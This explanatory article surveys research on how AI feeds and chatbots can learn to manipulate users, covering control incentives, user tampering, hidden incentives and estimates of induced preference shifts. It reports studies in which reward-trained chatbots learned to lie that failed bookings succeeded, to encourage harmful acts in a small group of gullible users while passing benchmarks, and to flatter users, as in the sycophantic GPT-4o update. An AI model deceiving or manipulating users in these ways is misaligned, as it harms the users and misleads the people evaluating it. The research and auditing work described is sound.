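# Detecting manipulative or harmful control behaviour in AI-driven systems

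## What counts as manipulative or harmful control of a user?

Like thermostats, many AI systems work by feedback. They measure something, choose an action, measure the result and adjust the next action. In a video feed, chatbot or companion app, the thing being controlled is largely a person, and the controller (the part of the system that chooses actions) can end up steering that person towards the operator's target and against their own interests. Researchers, auditors and regulators try to detect such cases, as well as cases where control software hides harmful behaviour from inspectors. They have no agreed definition of what they are looking for, and they would look in quite different places depending on which definition they used.

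### The user inside the loop

Take a short-video feed. The controller holds a record of what a user has watched. It scores candidate videos, puts one on the screen and logs whether the user watches to the end, likes it or swipes away. The log feeds the next round of scores. Meanwhile the video has had some effect on the user, who is now slightly more bored, or angrier, or keener on fishing. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, write this as a pair of equations. In slightly simplified notation, x(t) is the user's internal state at step t, r(t) the recommendation and y(t) the behaviour that the platform can observe:

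x(t+1) = f(x(t), r(t))

y(t) = g(x(t), r(t))

The function f describes how a recommendation changes the user, and g describes what the user does in response. The platform sees only y, never x, so a long viewing session might mean delight or a bad night. An opinion post on the OECD's AI site, *The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, objects that designers call behavioural tendencies "preferences" when the two often differ. Its example is a recovering alcoholic, who does not want offers of drink even though past behaviour might suggest otherwise. *The Problem of Behaviour and Preference Manipulation in AI Systems* (2022), by Hal Ashton and Matija Franklin, describes how, after many rounds, it becomes hard to tell whether the system has learned about its users, the users have changed, or the system has taught them to behave in a way that suits its objective.

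Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, describes a working feed in its *OneRec Technical Report* (2025). The model takes in a user's age and gender, their playtime, likes, follows and comments on the 20 most recent videos, and a compressed history of up to 100,000 videos. Kuaishou trains it partly by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system to earn a higher reward score. The model handled about a quarter of requests on the company's main app and its Lite version, and raised time spent in them by 0.54% and 1.24% respectively. These figures show that the model influenced behaviour, but they don't measure whether anyone was worse off. De Pasquale and colleagues call reinforcement learning in recommenders largely experimental and not yet widely deployed, so Kuaishou may be ahead of the field. The more usual feed ranks videos by predicted engagement, but this also creates a feedback loop,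 because clicks on today's ranking become training data for a later one.

The choice of reward matters a great deal. *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026) models a feed whose score rewards engagement and penalises both polarisation and large departures from the opinions users would form without recommendations. The feedback loop between feed and users is stable with suitable weights, but too much weight on engagement can make it unstable and work against the system's design goals. This result comes from a mathematical model, and real users may behave differently.

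Influencing the user is often the purpose of a product. A tutoring program that reorders maths exercises, for example, would be useless if it didn't change what students believe. So finding a feedback loop that includes a person is not enough to show manipulation or harm.

### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, use the tutoring case to argue against calling all intentional influence manipulative. They reviewed existing definitions and found that these differ in how they treat four properties: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They do not settle on one definition, and they focus on manipulation that designers did not intend.

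A system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour raises its reward in training. It has a control incentive if it can raise its reward by changing something such as a user's mood or tastes. For example, a feed rewarded for watch time has a control incentive if people who have watched an hour of a long series keep going so as not to waste the hour. Analysts can look for control incentives by drawing a causal diagram of the training set-up and checking for a path from the system's actions to its reward that runs through the user. An incentive does not always lead to the behaviour, since the feed may have too little data, or too little power over people, to exploit it. A language model can also pick up manipulative phrasing from its training text without being rewarded for it. The planning horizon matters too, because addiction to an app takes more than one video to develop.

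Carroll and colleagues use the word "intent" without claiming that a system is conscious. In their sense, a system has intent if it can be understood as planning or reasoning about how a behaviour affects its objective, which separates a steady pattern from a fluke. One test they review, from Ashton, requires that the system had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action causes the result, and benefits from it. Researchers could also change how the system's actions affect the world and see whether its policy adapts. For example, suppose a simulated feed shows gloomy clips late at night, and gloom lengthens sessions. If engineers remove gloom's effect on session length, retrain the feed, and the gloomy clips disappear, then that effect explains why the feed showed them.

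Much of this needs access that outsiders don't have, and even insiders can't easily determine what a large neural network "foresees". But a definition that leaves out intent would count some accidents as manipulation. For example, a feed that tries random videos to gather data will sometimes show one that is covert, harmful and well rewarded.

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is attempting to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Researchers can ask users about this directly, but users can be wrong, and the question itself may give them the idea, since respondents tend to agree with what an interviewer suggests. A substitute is to test how well users understand the system, for instance whether they can predict what it will do. It is unclear what a person has to know before the influence counts as open. Someone may know that an algorithm picks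 the videos but not that it counts seconds of playtime, or what it has inferred about them in particular. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any one answer fits every context, but still think covertness is probably a prerequisite for manipulation.

One definition of harm compares how well off the person is with how they would have been without the action, but nobody can observe that counterfactual. Even if someone could, they would still have to judge whether the change was bad, and that judgement will be politically contested if the change is a shift in political opinion. Small harms are also difficult to detect because they can accumulate. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of a user who stays on a platform without wanting to and so doesn't do the laundry. This hardly matters once, but repeated for long enough it adds up to years of lost time, and a detector that applies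 a threshold to each session would never flag it.

### Manipulation and its neighbours

Researchers use "manipulation" more narrowly than in everyday speech, where it covers most kinds of unwelcome influence. The differences between these kinds are easiest to see when the goal stays the same, so each of these invented examples involves a video app that is scored on watch time, and each takes place at midnight.

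| Form of influence | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Gives relevant facts or sound reasons that the person can weigh | A note that the user's lecture series has one six-minute part left, which is true |
| Nudging | Changes how the options appear and leaves them all open | The next video starts by default, and one tap stops it |
| Coercion | Removes every acceptable option but one | A threat to delete the user's saved videos unless they keep watching |
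| Deception | Causes a false belief | A banner that a friend is watching now, when no friend is |
| Manipulation | Bypasses or weakens reasoning, usually without the person's awareness | A friend's real message, held back until the minute when this user's resolve usually fails |

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) treats deception as a special case of manipulation, as do Carroll and colleagues. A manipulator can also use true statements. For example, someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane can talk about real, recent crashes. Coercion is different because it leaves the victim's reasoning intact, and the victim sees that only one option is left and sensibly takes it.

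Whether nudges are manipulative is disputed. Robert Noggle's survey *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) describes a surgeon who quotes a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% fatality rate because patients are then more likely to agree to surgery. Defenders point out that the surgeon has to frame the risk somehow, just as a feed has to put something first. The survey responds by comparing this to a crowded subway car, where passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle a man to bump his rival for a job out of the closing doors.

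Real exchanges also mix forms of influence. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, imagine a fitness coach who cites sound health research and shames the client's body in the same session. A detector that gives the whole session one label will mislabel part of it, so labelling each tactic makes more sense. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats the line between harmful manipulation and legitimate influence as hard to draw, so its section on manipulation also covers other kinds of persuasion.

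### What the philosophers propose

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as the use of information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. The held-back message fits this definition. Victims may lose money, but Susser and his co-authors think the deeper harm is to autonomy. Their definition has trouble with nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips, which people call manipulation even though they are easy to see. Defenders of the covertness view reply that a person who sees a guilt trip coming can weigh it like any other consideration. That may be right, but a detector built only for hidden influence would miss a companion app that responds to "goodnight" by acting hurt and pleading with the user to stay.

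In 1996, Noggle defined manipulation as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires, emotions or attention fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion falls short if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention falls short if it dwells on something that hardly bears on the choice. This definition covers guilt trips, because they produce more guilt than the facts warrant, but not plain nagging, since the target may see everything accurately and give in out of weariness. In 2025, Noggle widened the account to include mistakes in general, such as acting against one's own better judgement. That would cover getting a user to watch another video when they know it is time to sleep, though it is an open question whether pressure works by causing this kind of mistake.

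The 1996 version is hard to apply to software because it requires the influencer to regard the induced state as faulty, and a ranking algorithm doesn't hold views about which moods are appropriate. An auditor would need the rival version, in which the state is faulty by some standard independent of the influencer, and would then have to defend that standard.

The larger objection is that plenty of harmless or useful influence also bypasses reason. Graphic pictures of smoking's effects on the body may influence a smoker without telling them anything new, and dressing up for an interview can sway an employer while giving almost no evidence about the candidate. Defining "bypassing reason" as any non-rational influence would count road-safety films as manipulation, while limiting it to influence that skips deliberation altogether would cover little beyond hypnosis and an exaggerated idea of subliminal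 advertising.

A good result also doesn't settle whether influencing someone was acceptable. Making people organ donors unless they opt out greatly increases registrations, largely through inertia, but some critics still think it disrespects people's autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a harder example, in which a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner begins to waver and a friend uses a manipulative tactic to hold her to her decision. It seems plausible that the friend did the right thing on balance and that an honest method would have been better. Many philosophers therefore call manipulation wrong *pro tanto*, meaning that it always counts against an act but other considerations can outweigh it. Shlomo Cohen rejects even this and argues that manipulation isn't typically bad.

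Anne Barnhill, whose advice also appears in the encyclopedia's survey, advises identifying the specific feature that prompted the complaint and asking whether influence with that feature is a problem. This is probably the most usable advice for someone building a detector.

Michael Klenk suggests another way to avoid the question of intent. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025), he ties manipulation to indifference, meaning that the manipulator uses whichever method works without regard to whether it meets some ideal, such as giving the target good reasons. That describes a feed tuned purely for watch time rather well, and investigators can often learn from documents what a system is tuned for, without needing a theory of machine minds. However, read literally, the account would also cover a great many ordinary engagement-ranked feeds.

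### Process harm and outcome harm

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm. Process harm lies in the manipulative attempt itself, whether or not it succeeds. Outcome harm comes from the resulting change in belief, preference or behaviour. Either can occur alone. An AI system might give someone sound reasons to eat more healthily, and that person might then develop an eating disorder, which is outcome harm without manipulation. A fake countdown timer that the user ignores causes only process harm.

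The choice between process harm and outcome harm determines what a detector has to examine. To detect process harm, it examines the system's output and counts manipulative cues, which are identifiable tactics such as false urgency or an appeal to guilt. The count measures the system's propensity, or how often it uses such tactics, and a developer can obtain it before release. To detect outcome harm, an investigator has to study people who use the system and compare them with a control group. The comparison measures efficacy, or how far the system changes what people believe or do.

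El-Sayed and colleagues favour focusing on manipulative processes rather than harmful outcomes, partly because outcomes depend on the person. Advice to track calories can help one user but endanger another who is already underweight. They also expect manipulative processes to cause many of the harmful outcomes, so detecting those processes would also address much of the harm.

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 participants in the US, the UK and India, and found that the frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict success in changing beliefs or behaviour. A low count of tactics is therefore weak evidence that a system has little effect on people. The studies used success in changing beliefs or behaviour as a proxy for harm, because researchers can't ethically inflict serious harm on volunteers and must use small stakes. The EU's AI Act sets a higher bar, banning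 manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

Both papers deal with text, but a video feed may not generate any. Each video may be harmless and made by a third party. Any manipulation would then lie in how the feed selects, orders and times them. Inspecting the videos one at a time would not reveal it, so a search for process harm in a feed needs a log of what the user saw and when.

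### Harm that involves no manipulation

A controller can also do serious damage without influencing anyone's mind. Suppose software runs a delivery van's diesel engine, and its target is low fuel consumption. It reads temperature and load, adjusts the fuel and the exhaust treatment, measures the result and adjusts again. Treating the exhaust uses fuel, and the target doesn't account for nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs. The software therefore ends up treating the exhaust less at motorway speed, and people who live beside the road breathe in more nitrogen oxides.

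The incentive and the harm are both present, but the software isn't covert in the sense that Carroll and colleagues describe. Their covertness axis concerns whether a person notices a system's attempt to change them, and this software changes nobody's beliefs or choices. The harm is hidden only in the everyday sense that the gas is hard to see. Carroll and colleagues present their work as covering one part of the wider problem of AI systems' unwanted side effects, the part that concerns people's mental states. The van's pollution belongs to the rest of that problem. Detecting it requires measuring the exhaust on the road, because neither interviews with drivers nor a search for manipulative cues would reveal it.

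If the software also recognises an official test and treats the exhaust fully until the test ends, it is a defeat device, and it gives the inspector a false belief about the van's emissions. That belief helps keep the van on the road, but the injury to the residents doesn't depend on influencing anyone's reasoning, because they would breathe the same air if no inspector had ever come.

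## How can a system learn to manipulate people without being designed to?

The van's software caused pollution because its target included fuel use but not exhaust. Similarly, a feed scored on watch time has a target that leaves out how the videos affect the viewer. If agitated viewers watch for longer, the controller can raise its score by agitating them, even if no engineer intended or foresaw this. Clicks and thumbs-up ratings can cause the same problem, because they also come from people whose moods and beliefs the system can change.

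### A two-session example

Suppose a feed must choose between two clips this evening. The calm clip keeps the viewer for 5 minutes and leaves them much as they were, so tomorrow's session also lasts 5 minutes. The outrage clip puts the viewer off a little, so they stay for only 4 minutes, but they come back tomorrow still angry and stay for 9.

| Clip shown today | Minutes today | Minutes tomorrow | Total |
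|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Outrage | 4 | 9 | 13 |

A controller that counts only today's session picks calm, which gets 5 minutes compared with 4 for outrage, while one that counts both sessions picks outrage, which gets 13 minutes compared with 10 for calm. Only the planning horizon differs between the two cases, since the clips, the viewer and the measure of success are the same.

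Engineers often set the horizon with a discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the value of later rewards. The controller picks outrage when 4 + 9γ is greater than 5 + 5γ, which simplifies to γ greater than 1/4. Even a controller that discounts later rewards heavily will therefore pick outrage, as long as a minute tomorrow counts for more than a quarter of a minute today.

The extra minutes tomorrow come entirely from a change in the viewer. As with the tutoring program, that alone doesn't make the change bad.

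### Drawing the incentive

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) developed a way to find control incentives from a causal influence diagram, a drawing of how a system earns its score. The diagram has three types of node. Decision nodes, usually squares, stand for what the controller chooses. Utility nodes, usually diamonds, stand for things that count towards the score. Structure nodes, usually circles, stand for everything else that plays a part, such as the viewer's mood.

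An arrow from one node to another means the first directly affects the second. An arrow into a decision node means the controller has that information when it chooses. Arrows can't form a circle, so a feedback loop needs separate nodes for different times, such as one for the viewer's mood today and another for their mood tomorrow.

The two-session example needs one square (the clip), one circle (tomorrow's mood) and two diamonds (minutes today and minutes tomorrow). Its arrows are:

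clip → minutes today

clip → tomorrow's mood → minutes tomorrow

The diagram allows a control incentive on the viewer's mood if the arrows lead from the decision, through mood, to a utility node. The lower line is such a route. If the engineers drop tomorrow's minutes from the score, mood no longer leads to a utility node and the incentive disappears. The outrage clip would still make people angry, but only as a side effect.

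A system can learn to manipulate only what its decisions can affect. A viewer's mood before opening the app influences how long they watch, so controlling it would be useful, but nothing the feed shows later can change it.

The formal definition compares two expected scores, given what the controller knows. There is a control incentive on a variable X if, for every optimal policy,

E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

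Here U is the total score under that policy, and U(X_d) is what the score would be if X took the value that some decision d would have given it, while everything else stayed the same. In the example, the outrage clip is the best choice over two sessions, with a score of 13. If the viewer still saw the outrage clip but had the mood that the calm clip would have left them in, the score would fall to 4 + 5 = 9. The change in mood makes a difference of 4 minutes, so there is a control incentive on mood.

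Everitt and colleagues prove that no test based on the diagram alone can be better than the path test. At least some choices of numbers will produce the incentive if there is a path, and none can if there isn't. A missing path is therefore strong reassurance, provided the diagram is right, while a path is only a reason to look further.

The diagram also can't show how strong an incentive is. If outrage lengthened tomorrow's session to 5.5 minutes instead of 9, the diagram would be the same. An angry viewer would still watch slightly longer tomorrow than a calm one, but outrage would total 9.5 minutes over the two days against 10 for calm, so the best policy would be not to provoke the viewer.

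### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, applied these diagrams to news feeds. A simple diagram of a feed would contain only recommendations, the record of clicks and the reward. They argue that the diagram also needs a node for each user's actual interests, which the feed can't observe. In their example, two students, Alice and Bob, have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The feed has identical records for both, but Alice is more likely than Bob to click on an article about national politics.

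Once that node is in place, there are two sorts of route from a recommendation to the reward. One is harmless:

recommendation → clicks → reward

This is just a feed earning its score by showing people things they like. The other runs through the person:

recommendation → interests → later clicks → reward

Kasirzadeh and Evans call the use of this route "user tampering". They argue that nearly all leading designs for feeds trained by reinforcement learning contain the route, because what people read affects their interests and these designs count later engagement as well as the next click.

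Everitt and colleagues suggest removing the route by training a separate model of the user's original preferences, then rewarding the feed for the clicks this model predicts instead of the clicks it actually gets. The feed would then get no extra reward for changing the user's opinions. But Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that people also change for their own reasons. Someone who takes up politics after an election would keep getting a feed based on their old interests, and updating the model from their recent clicks would restore the route. Other proposals penalise changes that the feed causes in users, or block only certain routes in the diagram, but these need an estimate of how the user would have changed without the feed.

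### Why an incentive isn't proof

Kasirzadeh and Evans distinguish between tampering that a system could learn and tampering that it has learned. A feed "exploits" user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations didn't affect preferences. This makes the earlier idea of retraining the gloomy late-night feed more precise. The definition is good but hard to apply to a commercial feed, because nobody can retrain the feed on people whose interests never respond to what they see.

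One simulation tested a feed that recommended articles to five simulated users, ranging from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. The feed made 30 recommendations to each user, choosing from left-wing, centrist and right-wing articles. The strongly left-wing user, for instance, began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Based on research on polarisation, the simulation assumed that seeing articles from the opposing side strengthened users' preference for their own side. The feed used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much reward each action will bring in the long run.

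With left-wing users, the trained feed used roughly the first quarter of its recommendations to identify their political views. It then showed them mainly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on, and in the second half switched to left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The centrist user wasn't susceptible to polarisation in this simulation, and the feed simply showed that user centrist articles.

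The result shows that an ordinary algorithm can find and use a polarising effect without being instructed to. It doesn't show that real feeds polarise people, because the researchers built the effect into the simulation. Q-learning arrived at the polarising strategy each time they retrained it, even though a crude policy got a similar reward. That policy recommended articles at random for the first third and then stuck with whichever source had done best.

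### Short-sighted learners

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that making the controller count only the current session, as in the version of the example that picks calm, can fail to fix the problem.

Some systems can change the data they later receive. A feed scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by improving its predictions or by making its users easier to predict. It can do the latter by changing users' interests or driving away people whose clicks are hard to guess. The incentive to do this is "hidden" if the learner behaves as though it weren't there, and "revealed" if the learner would pick up the behaviour given enough capacity and training. Making the learner short-sighted is meant to keep the incentive hidden. A learner may still not act on a revealed incentive, for instance if another way of raising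 its score works better.

Two very simple tests check which learners keep the incentive hidden. In one, a deliberately bad guess about one number makes another number easier to predict at the next step. In the other, the learner chooses at each step whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating loses the learner half a point immediately but gains it a full point at the next step, the same structure as the outrage clip. A learner that counts only the current reward should always defect. Ordinary short-sighted learners passed both tests.

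The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth and makes small random changes to the copies' settings. With large populations, the learners often ended up cooperating, although each was still optimizing only its current reward.

The two-session example shows why. Suppose a company runs 20 short-sighted feeds, each with its own users, and one happens to favour outrage. On the first day, users spend 4 minutes on that feed and 5 on each of the others. On the second day, they spend 9 minutes on it and still 5 on the others. If the company compares the feeds on the second day, it replaces the weaker ones with copies of the outrage feed. None of the feeds planned ahead, but the company selected on results that included the delayed effects of earlier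 choices. Repeated retraining could have the same effect whenever a company keeps the version with the best recent figures, and so could an A/B test, which compares versions of a product on separate groups of users.

This can also happen without selection. Krueger and colleagues also tried Q-learning with a discount factor of zero and no population, and in three of five runs it kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. A learner that is cooperating now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so it tends to receive the delayed point while cooperating and credits the point to its current action.

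They also built a toy news feed, in which population-based training made predictions accurate sooner but also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. It caused more change than ordinary training only in learners that were more than 60% accurate, and less change below that level. A weak prototype could therefore look safe even if a stronger version of the same system would not be.

As a remedy, they proposed repeatedly moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that each learner's delayed gains go to whichever learner comes next. In the company example, another feed would get the 9 minutes. The remedy worked well in the two simple tests but not in the toy news feed.

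### Training chatbots on approval

A chatbot can be rewarded for a thumbs-up in much the same way as a feed is rewarded for minutes. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when some of the people giving the ratings are easy to exploit. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training, and repeatedly trained it to produce more of what simulated users had rated highly and less of what they had rated poorly. There were about 128,000 opening situations in four settings:

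- In therapy-style chats, users wanted support for something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rewarded the chatbot for encouraging it.
- In booking chats, the booking tool failed, and users reacted badly to being told so.
- In advice chats, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and gave better ratings later if they had tried it and enjoyed it.
- In political chats, users rewarded agreement with their views.

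Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds of training in all four cases. The chatbot encouraged drug use and violence, told users that failed bookings had gone through, left out the risks of harmful activities and agreed with extreme political views. Larger models from another family, Gemma-2, developed similar problems.

None of this required a long horizon, since the conversations lasted only one or two turns. In the booking case, the message shapes what the user believes about the booking, and that belief leads to a thumbs-up. The user doesn't know what happened, but their standards stay the same. Williams and colleagues therefore call this "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes in people. They also tried training over as many as 10 steps, but it was unstable and produced no significant increase in harm.

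Not everyone in a therapy-style chat would reward bad advice, so the researchers repeated that experiment with a mixed population. Most users now gave higher ratings to sound advice, but a minority still rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour. The background descriptions of these users suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the model learned to identify them and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The model also learned to do this when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

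Testing a chatbot on typical users could easily miss the harmful behaviour, since on average only two in every hundred would encounter it. Standard benchmarks for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

The researchers tried two remedies. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was. They also used an LLM judge (a language model that labels another system's outputs) to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about the failed booking and began discouraging users from travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This behaviour is harder to detect because a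 friend might say the same thing.

The study's main weakness is that it had no real users. In most settings the same small model played both the chatbot and the person rating it, and the researchers call the advice setting unrealistic. They argue that the 2% result makes this less of a problem, because only a few real people need to give this kind of feedback. That seems a fair argument about the incentive, but it doesn't show how often commercial training, which combines many reward signals, would produce the same behaviour.

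### The GPT-4o update

A commercial case came within months. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday, 27 April, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

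In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI first attributed the model's behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback. A longer post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably made the shift worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

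OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, but none measured sycophancy specifically. Users in an A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

Users in OpenAI's A/B test preferred this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily, according to four employees quoted by the Khaleej Times in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. If return rates influenced the choice, OpenAI was selecting on a delayed effect, much like the company with 20 feeds. The Decoder, summarising an investigation by the *New York Times*, reports that the team responsible for the model's tone found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. OpenAI gives a milder account, saying that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged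 sycophancy.

This is probably the clearest known case of user approval pushing a widely used chatbot in a harmful direction. But OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment, and the posts don't report retraining the model without the thumbs-up signal. OpenAI made several changes at once, so it is uncertain how much user ratings contributed.

### Newer evidence, for and against

Companies also train models on ratings from paid annotators, but the evidence about this kind of training has become weaker. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, reported that such training made models better at convincing people their answers were right without making the answers more accurate. Williams and colleagues had cited that study, which used human subjects, to support their own simulated results.

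In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious problems in the original study's code. In one task the model had to answer questions about a story, but the code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model, which scored the answers, was not given the story at all. The model therefore had little chance of answering correctly and could only learn to sound convincing. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll supplied the full stories and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the misleading pattern disappeared.

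They re-ran only one of the original set-ups and didn't repeat the part with human subjects. They also accept that optimising for users' approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in real products. Carroll was a joint first author of the study on simulated user feedback, so the criticism doesn't come from a rival group. An annotator is also harder to manipulate than a user, because the model usually has no information about the particular annotator who will rate its answer.

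Other work points the opposite way. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to compete for simulated audiences. On simulated social media, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, though this relative figure doesn't show how common disinformation was at the start. A 6.3% increase in simulated sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. This happened even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. Because these audiences were simulated too, the study adds little on how real people would respond.

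The best evidence on real people comes from their ratings of chatbot conversations. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Even the most common type of severe case appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. A few users acted on false beliefs that the chatbot had endorsed, and most of them expressed continued belief and no regret, so a later rating might not have corrected the earlier one.

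This supports the assumption behind the simulations that some real users reward responses that may be bad for them. It doesn't show that training on those ratings made Claude worse, and people who rate conversations may not be typical of users. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which companies use to score responses during training. This one was meant to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes preferred the response with more potential for distortion, so replacing users' ratings with such a model doesn't necessarily remove the incentive.

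## How can a change caused by the system be told from a change that would have happened anyway?

People's interests, moods and opinions change even without software. Someone might get gloomier every winter. Many changes are also welcome, as when a person learns to cook from videos. So comparing people before and after they use a system can't show that it affected them, let alone that it manipulated them.

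### Subtracting a baseline

The usual remedy is to compare what happened with what would have happened under some alternative, called the baseline. The difference is the induced shift:

induced shift = outcome with the system − outcome under the baseline

Suppose outrage content makes up a 0.20 share of a user's interests when she joins a video app. After six months with its ranked feed, the share is 0.50. With a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first, it would have reached 0.30, because there was an election and the accounts she follows posted about it. With no app, it would have stayed at 0.20. The induced shift therefore depends on the baseline:

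- Against a chronological feed, it is 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20.
- Against no app, it is 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30.

Both figures are correct. The 0.20 is the effect of ranking the videos, and the 0.30 is the effect of the whole app. An engineer deciding whether to change the ranking needs the smaller figure, while a parent deciding whether to allow the app needs the larger one.

Her interest in outrage also rose by 0.30 between joining and the end of the six months, but this matches the second figure only because she wouldn't have changed without the app. Another user's share might stay at 0.20 throughout when it would have fallen to 0.10 without the app. A before-and-after comparison would show no change, even though the induced shift is 0.10.

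Nobody can observe how a person who used a system would have changed without it, so researchers have to estimate this. They can run a randomised A/B test, or build a model of users and predict how each version of the system would affect them. A test gives better evidence, but it exposes people to the system, so a company that wants an answer before anyone uses the system needs a model.

### Predicting the shift before release

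*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) shows how to forecast the way a new feed would change a user's tastes. The researchers train a model on records of what earlier feeds showed people and what those people picked. The model estimates a user's current tastes from this history and uses them to predict the next pick. To forecast a new feed's effect, the researchers let it choose some items, have the model predict which one the user picks, add both to the history and repeat. The method requires an assumption about how tastes lead to picks, and the researchers assumed that people are more likely to pick what they like more.

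Their baseline is a "natural" shift, which would ideally be the change in a person who could take in all the available content and fully control how their tastes developed. No such person exists, so the researchers instead use a feed that shows items at random.

They also use a different measure from the simple subtraction above. It takes the items a user picks under the new feed and values each one twice, once with the tastes she has developed under that feed and once with the tastes she would have had under the baseline:

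distance = sum over all picks of (value with induced tastes − value with baseline tastes)

For example, suppose a clip's value to the user equals its topic's share of her interests. If she picks an outrage clip at the end of the six months, that adds 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 to the distance from the chronological baseline. A large distance means the feed is satisfying tastes she wouldn't otherwise have.

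To penalise such shifts, the researchers train the feed on the sum of three scores: the value of users' picks judged by their current tastes, by their initial tastes and by their natural-shift tastes. A feed that makes people love something they would otherwise have hated gains on the first score but loses on the other two.

They tested the method on simulated users, whose true tastes they knew. They also made users with certain tastes more predictable, so a feed could raise engagement by moving people towards those tastes. A feed trained by reinforcement learning for long-term engagement did that. Users' tastes also drifted under the random feed, though in a different direction, so comparing users only with their initial tastes would have meant attributing some natural change to the trained feed.

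| Long-term feed | Value with current tastes (engagement) | Value with initial tastes | Value with natural-shift tastes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| With penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The researchers trained the penalised feed to maximise the total, so the rise in that total is not very impressive. The change from −1.09 to 4.57 is more informative, because it means that users' picks would now also have appealed to the people they would otherwise have become. But engagement fell by about 30%. Kuaishou thought a 0.54% gain in time spent was worth reporting, so few companies would willingly accept a loss near 30%.

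The figures in the table use the simulated users' true tastes, which a real company wouldn't know. The researchers' learned model ranked the same two feeds correctly but made the unpenalised feed look much better than it was. That feed's true distance from the natural shift was 7.49 − (−1.09) = 8.58, but the model's estimates give only 3.53. A company could use such a model to choose between two feeds, but if it set a fixed limit on the acceptable shift, a bad feed might pass.

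### Removing the incentive to cause a shift

Engineers can also try to ensure that the controller gains nothing by changing the user. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) does this by marking part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, as a "delicate state", meaning that it is hard to say what it should be and easy to do damage by deliberately influencing it.

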